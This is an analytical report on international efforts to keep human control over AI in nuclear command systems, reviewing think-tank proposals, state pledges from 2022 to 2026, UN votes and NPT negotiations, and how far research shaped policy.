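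Testing standards would set out how engineers check that a system does its job, how often they repeat the checks and how other specialists try to break it. In March Su and colleagues suggested that allies could begin with military AI relevant to nuclear decisions. They gave AUKUS as an example because its members already share some AI software, although the NPT would limit how far they could extend that sharing to nuclear weapons. In October they added that national regulators could set stricter rules for riskier systems, as the EU's AI Act does for civilian AI. The act excludes military systems, so a defence ministry would have to write its own version.

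They also suggested a shutdown mechanism, based on a promise technology companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to act if a model posed intolerable risks. This would be useful for a program that gives advice. It would be more dangerous in an early-warning system, because a shutdown during a crisis could leave a state unable to detect an attack, and an enemy might try to trigger the shutdown. An early-warning system would need a tested backup.

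Su and colleagues suggested banning autonomous nuclear weapon systems as a near-term goal, since they thought none was yet in operation. They thought a ban might also need to cover dual-capable platforms, which can carry nuclear or conventional weapons. Otherwise a state could avoid the ban by calling its system conventional. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, published in War on the Rocks, Depp and Scharre had already called for agreements on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles.

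This closes a loophole but makes the ban harder to accept. An air force that wants an uncrewed bomber only for conventional attacks might have to give it up because the aircraft could also carry a nuclear bomb. Su and colleagues do not define "autonomous nuclear weapon system". A definition that covers any weapon that steers itself after launch would include ordinary ballistic missiles, while one limited to weapons that choose their own targets might exempt Poseidon. Negotiators could avoid this problem by banning nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles that can patrol or travel for long periods without human contact.

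### Rules from the cold war, hotlines and declarations

The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea set rules for how captains should behave near each other's ships, rather than limiting the number of ships. For example, it barred them from aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships in mock attacks. The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities covered acts such as the hazardous use of lasers and harmful interference with command networks, so it offers a partial model for rules on cyberattacks against nuclear command.

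Su and colleagues suggested similar rules for provocative uses of AI. Their examples include the AUKUS work on sonar data for tracking Chinese submarines and a Chinese satellite, believed to carry AI processors, that photographed an American naval base in Virginia. They date the photographs to May 2024 but cite an article from April 2022, so at least one of the dates must be wrong.

Rules would work better if they covered visible actions, such as how close an underwater drone may come to a submarine, because a captain can see whether another ship has aimed its guns but not whether an algorithm has processed that ship's sonar data. Su and colleagues also pointed to the voluntary 2014 code for unplanned naval encounters, which China, France, Russia and the United States have joined. Rules for uncrewed vessels would have to specify who answers radio calls.

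Hotlines are the most familiar of the proposals. Moscow and Washington set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed on another link for cyber incidents in 2013. Su and colleagues thought a line for AI incidents could be particularly useful to India and Pakistan. A caller could explain that a drone had crossed the border because of a software fault, if the caller knew the cause and was willing to admit it. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced an AI-incident channel with China after a summit between the two presidents.

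A national declaration would describe a government's plans for AI in nuclear forces and commit it to safe use. This is easy for a state that already publishes its nuclear policy but almost impossible for Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues suggested that the UN Security Council could endorse such commitments, which might encourage more states to make them but would not show whether states kept them.

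A UN study could ask all governments which risks they consider most urgent, and discuss human control in nuclear forces separately from the talks on conventional weapons. The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so a single state could block that discussion there. Some non-nuclear states distrust talks on risk reduction because they think the talks make possessing nuclear weapons seem normal. Some of their officials also worry that a rule about human control could legitimise a human decision to use nuclear weapons.

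### Why SIPRI gave up on a new forum

In March Su and colleagues thought that a separate forum on AI and nuclear weapons "could be a valuable step", because it could connect talks now held in different settings. By October they considered such a forum unrealistic, because relations between nuclear-armed states were poor and the states' military AI was at such different stages of development that there was no common technical starting point. They did not explain why their view had changed.

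The P5 talks and the NPT leave out some nuclear-armed states, and the treaty governing the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons limits what diplomats can discuss. Su and colleagues therefore suggested starting discussions in REAIM and in Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND), an informal initiative involving officials from over 40 states. These meetings could develop ideas for the P5 or, later, for a UN expert group.

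This is a sensible way to begin, because the same distrustful governments would have to agree on a new forum's members and mandate before discussing AI there. But CEND is unlikely to reach consensus, as Su and colleagues acknowledged in March. States can discuss ideas in informal meetings for years without having to accept them.

Verification would remain a problem in any forum. In March Su and colleagues described the access needed to check AI in nuclear systems as "practically impossible", even between cooperating states. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also recommends that states manage the risks through self-imposed limits. Such limits do not depend on a rival's honesty, but they do little to reassure the rival.

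### A number instead of a promise

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), Saltini and Pan argue that promises of human control give "little more than an illusion of safety" unless states can show that the risk of a mistaken launch is low enough. They want states to set a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as one in 10 million years, and judge any combination of people and machines against it.

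They take the idea from the regulation of civilian nuclear power. A prescriptive rule specifies which safety equipment an operator must install, while a performance-based rule sets a result and lets the operator decide how to achieve it. By 1986 the American regulator had adopted a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Engineers estimate the risk by tracing each possible fault through the safeguards that might stop it.

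Saltini and Pan describe the same method for a case in which AI invents a threat. Suppose this happens once a year on average, and one time in ten during a crisis. In calm times each of three safeguards fails once in 100 cases, but in a crisis the two human ones fail once in ten:

| Step | Calm | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Invented threats per year | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A second system fails to correct the error | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
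| Officers fail to check the source data | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| The leader orders a launch | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Accidental launches per year | 0.0000009 | 0.00001 |

The total is about 0.000011 a year, or one launch in 92,000 years, which is roughly 110 times the proposed limit. More than 90% of the risk comes from crises. A government could respond by improving the checks that officers make under pressure, or by removing the AI from that part of the system.

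But nobody knows the real probabilities. Added together, the nuclear-armed states have had the weapons for roughly 500 years without an accidental launch. Even if those years were independent and comparable, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk was below about 1 in 170 a year for each state. The proposed limit is some 60,000 times lower. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method deals poorly with human and organisational failures, which matter most in a nuclear crisis, so they want to keep several layers of safeguards whatever the calculation shows.

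A numerical limit would be no easier to verify than a promise, because each state would calculate its own risk from secret data. It could also give a false impression of precision. A ban on launch without human approval is easier to state, and an accusation of breaking it is easier to understand. In October Su and colleagues accepted part of the criticism, concluding that a commitment to human control may not be a meaningful safeguard without definitions, accountability and technical benchmarks.

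Saltini and Pan want the United States and China to agree on safety objectives first and then involve other states. They accept that governments may find they cannot measure the risk with any confidence, or that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile, because it would show that a promise of human control was not enough.

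## State pledges of human control since 2022 and the part the research played

No nuclear-armed state has adopted a numerical limit of the kind Saltini and Pan propose. By October 2026, six of the nine had promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, but none had done so in a treaty, and some promises cover much more than others. Britain, France and the United States made the first of these promises in July 2022, two years after SIPRI's main report on AI and nuclear forces and more than a year before the ELN's study of the P5.

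### Five statements, 2022–2024

| Date | Statement | Wording on nuclear weapons | Nuclear-armed states behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2022 | Working paper for the NPT review conference | "Human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Britain, France, United States |
| 27 October 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use | United States |
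| February 2023, revised November 2023 | Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | The working paper's formula in the first version, nothing in the final one | Led by the United States; Britain and France also endorsed the final version |
| 10 September 2024 | Blueprint for Action, from the second REAIM summit, in Seoul | The working paper's formula, with a proviso about nuclear disarmament | Britain, France, Pakistan, United States |
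| 16 November 2024 | Statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Lima | "Maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | China, United States |

In the working paper, the three governments listed practices they considered responsible for nuclear-weapon states and presented human control as their long-standing policy. Three months later, the American review extended the commitment to decisions to end nuclear use. It also replaced "control and involvement" with "in the loop", and the Biden administration did not explain whether the two phrases meant the same thing.

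More than 60 states endorsed the Blueprint, including Pakistan, the only one of the four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT to do so. China did not endorse it, but two months later in Lima, Xi agreed with Biden on a narrower promise of human control that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two presidents signed no joint document, and each government published its own account of the meeting. Biden left office nine weeks later.

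### The sentence that disappeared

The United States presented the first version of the Political Declaration in February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague. That version repeated the 2022 working paper's sentence on human control of nuclear weapons almost word for word, but addressed it to all states. The final version, published that November, omitted the sentence.

The usual explanation is that some non-nuclear states feared the sentence would legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons. Endorsing it would have meant accepting a rule for how other governments should decide to use them. The phrase "sovereign decisions" also made nuclear use sound like an ordinary right of states. The sentence would have been especially awkward for parties to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans any use.

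American diplomats could have answered that a safety rule does not imply approval of what it regulates, just as the laws of war do not imply approval of war. But keeping the sentence might have lost them signatures, and they gave up little by dropping it, because the three nuclear-armed states most likely to endorse the Declaration had already made the promise elsewhere. More than 50 states had endorsed the final version by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not, so the sentence would not have bound them.

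Diplomats later met the objection through the wording of their texts. In the Blueprint they made the promise "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", and a 2025 UN General Assembly resolution uses the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" four times.

### The General Assembly resolution of 2025

Mexico proposed that resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. It was the Assembly's first attempt to address AI in nuclear command (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved it on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

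The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, whether or not they use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asks them to tell "relevant forums" how they carry out these policies, voluntarily and as far as national security allows.

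Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. The four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT could also say that the request to publish policies does not apply to them, because the Assembly addressed it to "nuclear-weapon States".

Six nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. The other three votes against came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. All nuclear weapons states either opposed the resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. China therefore abstained, as did India and Pakistan if RSIS was counting all nine nuclear-armed states.

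France and Britain voted against a UN General Assembly resolution that quotes their promise of human control with approval, but this does not mean they have abandoned the promise. They had promised human control over critical actions, while the Assembly demanded it over whole systems and wanted governments to publish how they apply it. The resolution also opens by reaffirming that disarmament is the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of nuclear deterrence.

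The resolution attributes the broader promise only to France and Britain. It mentions the United States only alongside China, for the narrower Lima statement, although Washington co-wrote the 2022 working paper. Perhaps the drafters were unsure whether Donald Trump's administration still stood by the broader wording.

American diplomats said they opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general because it could lead to centralised global control over a critical technology. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024. France and Britain were not among the five states that opposed the companion resolution, so they seem to have objected to the nuclear resolution in particular.

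In *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi, judged the nuclear resolution a cautious step that rivalry and uneven commitments would limit. The resolution's most practical effect was to put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda for 2026.

On 19 October 2026 Manish Tewari, a member of parliament speaking for India in that year's disarmament debate, said that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". The headline of News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) suggests a broader position, but the words the article quotes from Tewari cover only the decision, like the Lima statement.

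### Fewer signatures in A Coruña

Support for the REAIM process, one of SIPRI's suggested starting points for talks, fell at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document at first, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The number later rose to 45, according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), but was still well below the total for the Seoul summit.

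France, Pakistan and Britain are the only nuclear-armed states on the list of endorsers. RSIS (2026) reported that this was the first REAIM document that neither China nor the United States endorsed, and thought it unclear whether there would be another summit. The principles Dawn describes concern military AI in general, such as human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command, so the 2024 Blueprint remains the most important REAIM text on nuclear weapons.

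### Shrinking drafts at the 2026 NPT conference

The NPT parties had a chance to adopt a pledge of human control by consensus at their review conference in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. On 6 May the conference president, Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft that called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Many delegations supported this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026), but several wanted the text to refer specifically to decisions on nuclear use.

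A government could say it controls its weapons at all times because soldiers guard them and crews must act before a launch, even if software has shaped the decision to fire. Viet's second draft, a week later, added a reference to the risks of emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence", according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*.

Rauf (2026) writes in *The Bomb Wins Again* that the final draft had no language on AI in nuclear command, and that Russia alone had opposed such language in earlier drafts. His account is credible because he compared the last two versions paragraph by paragraph, but other observers do not confirm it. Elbahtimy (2026) does not mention AI in his list of notable deletions in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute two late deletions to Russian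 objections, of passages on North Korea and on the safety of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

Delegations still could not agree on the document after the AI language was removed, so Viet withheld it. He named a sentence about Iran as a very important reason. If Rauf is right, Britain, France and the United States were prepared to accept AI language in an NPT text less than six months after voting against the Assembly's resolution. They may have objected to the resolution's terms rather than its subject. But a government can also stay silent when it knows that another will object. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove more specific disarmament commitments from the drafts.

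The parties to the prohibition treaty did not need the agreement of any nuclear-armed state. At their first review conference, late in 2026, they called on the nine nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. All nine stayed away, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The 75 parties include some of the strongest opponents of anything that makes nuclear use seem acceptable. They could ask for human control without appearing to accept nuclear use because they also demanded, in the same declaration, an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons.

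### American law and talks with China

A US president can replace a posture review without Congress, so an act of Congress is a more durable commitment. In April 2023 a group of American legislators introduced a bill to prohibit spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

Congress adopted a milder provision in the defence authorisation act that Biden signed in December 2024. The provision made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks on whether an order is genuine and the requirement that people take positive action to carry out a president's decision. It does not cut off funding or ban any system, and it deals more with carrying out orders than with the information a president receives.

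The Lima promise depends on relations between Washington and Beijing. Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 May 2026 and said afterwards that they had discussed "denuclearization". When a reporter asked what Xi had committed to, Trump replied he did not want to say anybody had committed, according to the Arms Control Association.

After the leaders' September summit, the United States announced an AI-incident channel along with a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The channel would carry alerts about AI problems that could threaten national security, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026). It could help in a crisis if, for example, a faulty program caused an intrusion into a military network. But a promise to report accidents does not oblige either side to keep a person in charge of a launch. The governments planned another exchange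 by November, when they could reaffirm the Lima statement.

### Where the nine states stand

| State | Public commitment | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Human involvement in all critical actions (2022 and 2024); human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024); policy provision in law (2024) | Voted against the 2025 resolution; did not endorse the 2026 REAIM text |
| Britain | Human involvement in all critical actions (2022 and 2024) | Voted against the 2025 resolution; endorsed the 2026 REAIM text |
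| France | Same as Britain | Same as Britain |
| Pakistan | Human involvement in all critical actions, through the Blueprint (2024) | Endorsed the 2026 REAIM text |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Abstained on the 2025 resolution; did not endorse the 2026 REAIM text |
| India | Principle that humans should take the decision (2026) | Too recent to judge |
| Russia | None | Voted against the 2025 resolution; reportedly opposed AI language at the NPT conference |
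| Israel | None known | Voted against the 2025 resolution |
| North Korea | None known | Voted against the 2025 resolution |

Four states have accepted the broader formula and two the narrower one. Russia is the most important nuclear-armed state to have accepted neither, since it and the United States hold about 90 per cent of all nuclear weapons. Russian specialists generally support human control, but neither their writings nor General Karakaev's remarks amount to a commitment by the state.

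Pakistan's position is less firm than it looks in the table. Pakistan endorsed a long document about military AI, whereas Britain, France and the United States wrote the nuclear formula themselves and described it as their policy. Tewari's speech is also weaker than a change in India's published doctrine would be.

### Who wrote the wording

Most of the wording came from governments. The 2022 formula was in the first version of the Political Declaration and again in the Blueprint, and the General Assembly quoted it in 2025. SIPRI's 2020 report had asked nuclear-armed states to agree on limits to AI in nuclear forces, but did not propose this formula. The ELN's study of the P5 appeared 15 months after the working paper, in the same month as the Declaration's final version, so it came too late to influence the formula and probably too late to influence its removal from the Declaration.

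American officials had supported human control over nuclear use for years. In September 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause before adopting AI. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created by Congress, recommended that the United States publicly affirm its "existing" policy that only people can authorise nuclear use. It also recommended seeking similar commitments from Russia and China.

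Events over the next three years closely followed that recommendation. The United States published its promise in 2022. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, told reporters that Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, and China made one six months later. Because the recommendation named both the act and the countries, this match is much stronger evidence of the commission's influence than the order of events alone. But the commission described the policy as already existing, so it can claim credit at most for making the policy public and spreading it to other countries.

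Britain also promised separately, in its Defence AI Strategy of June 2022, to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. The strategy came out six weeks before the joint working paper.

The research may have had more influence on the 2025 resolution. Its preamble refers to hallucinations, automation bias, shorter decision times and accidental nuclear use, all of which the two institutes had discussed. Its request that states report their measures to relevant forums resembles Saltini's 2023 proposal that the P5 describe how they handle AI risks in their reports to NPT meetings.

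However, these ideas were common by 2025, and the Assembly cites no research institute. One passage refers to "cognitive and automation biases impacting training data and algorithmic design", but automation bias affects a machine's users, not its training data. Diplomats working closely from SIPRI's reports would probably not have made that mistake, although negotiators often combine phrases from several delegations without checking the result.

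The objections of non-nuclear states had a clearer influence, and help explain both the missing sentence in the Declaration and the disarmament provisos in the later texts.

### How the subject reached the agenda

It is more plausible that the institutes influenced what governments discuss. SIPRI held its regional workshops in 2018 and 2019, when few officials were discussing AI in nuclear forces. The ELN presented its work to diplomats in Vienna in March 2024 and at an NPT meeting in Geneva that July. Saltini routinely briefed foreign ministries, NATO, the EU's diplomatic service and delegations to the Conference on Disarmament, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' biography, *Alice Saltini*. The biography does not describe what any of them did afterwards.

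Some contributors to SIPRI's first volume of essays also had a direct role in policy. Kaspersen and King were UN disarmament officials when they wrote for it, six years before the Assembly's resolution. Horowitz later led the Pentagon office that rewrote the American directive on autonomous weapons. He had published on autonomy and nuclear stability before joining the SIPRI project, which gave his views a wider audience but was not their source.

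Official papers provide little evidence that the research influenced the pledges. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee warned in *Proceed with Caution*, its report on AI in weapon systems, that AI could threaten second-strike forces and make an adversary more likely to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. The ELN had released its P5 study only 18 days earlier, and the British pledge was already 16 months old. Any influence the research had on the committee could have affected parliamentary scrutiny of the pledge, but not the pledge itself.

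Su and colleagues cite that report, along with a working paper on emerging technologies that the Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament, a group of states, submitted to NPT parties in April 2025. These citations show that researchers read government papers, but government papers citing the research would be better evidence of its influence.

The Stockholm Initiative paper appeared a month after SIPRI's March 2025 report on governing AI in nuclear forces. Sweden and Germany, which both fund SIPRI, belong to the Initiative. The paper raised the danger that anti-satellite weapons pose to nuclear command, a subject SIPRI had also studied. The two governments may have learned from the research, funded it because they already cared about the subject, or both. The dates alone don't show which.

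The American and Chinese governments had other channels for exploring the idea, some more direct than a European think tank. Specialists from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had discussed AI and security since 2019. American and Chinese officials held their own talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That June, five months before the Lima meeting, P5 experts met online to discuss AI and nuclear weapons, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy published a summary.

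The ELN may nevertheless have helped Washington make its case. The State Department supported the P5 study after publishing its own pledge, so it was not paying to learn what American policy should be. At the Vienna event, experts on China, France and Russia described a consensus on human control, according to the European Leadership Network (2024). Six weeks later Dean appealed to China and Russia. An independent study in which Chinese specialists already accepted human control would have helped an American official prepare that appeal. No official has publicly confirmed that anyone used it this way.

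The institutes probably mattered more to governments without nuclear specialists. A small foreign ministry that has to vote on AI in nuclear command needs someone to explain what the systems do and how they could fail. This may help explain why so many states were ready to support a resolution in 2025, but it is an inference from their needs. Mexico also had its own reasons, as a long-standing advocate of disarmament and a party to the prohibition treaty.

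A government that funds research and discussion on military AI may still oppose even non-binding texts about it. According to ETV Bharat, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research set up a centre on AI, peace and security in 2026 with money from all five NPT nuclear powers. Two of them, Russia and the United States, had voted against both of the UN General Assembly's 2025 resolutions on military AI.

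### Whether any government decided differently

There is no public evidence that either institute's work led a nuclear-armed state to cancel a program, change its alert posture or remove software from its nuclear forces. Britain, France and the United States described their promise as existing policy. No nuclear-armed state has adopted Saltini's moratorium on high-risk models or SIPRI's proposed ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, and Russia continued to test Poseidon.

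This does not prove that the research had no effect on decisions. Nuclear planning is secret, and an official who added a safeguard after a briefing would have reason not to announce it. The pledges could also constrain later decisions, because an engineer or legislator can cite them against a proposal to automate part of the launch process. The research would then matter because it makes vague promises more specific, for example by examining which actions are "critical" to a decision.

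India's statement has an unusually clear precedent. In May 2023 the strategist Prakash Menon, a retired Indian general, published an article arguing that India should declare it would not use AI to launch nuclear weapons autonomously. Tewari said nearly the same thing at the United Nations three and a half years later. Su and colleagues cite Menon's article as part of an unofficial Indian debate that includes other retired officers and academics. India's officials could have drawn on that debate without reading anything by SIPRI or the European Leadership Network.
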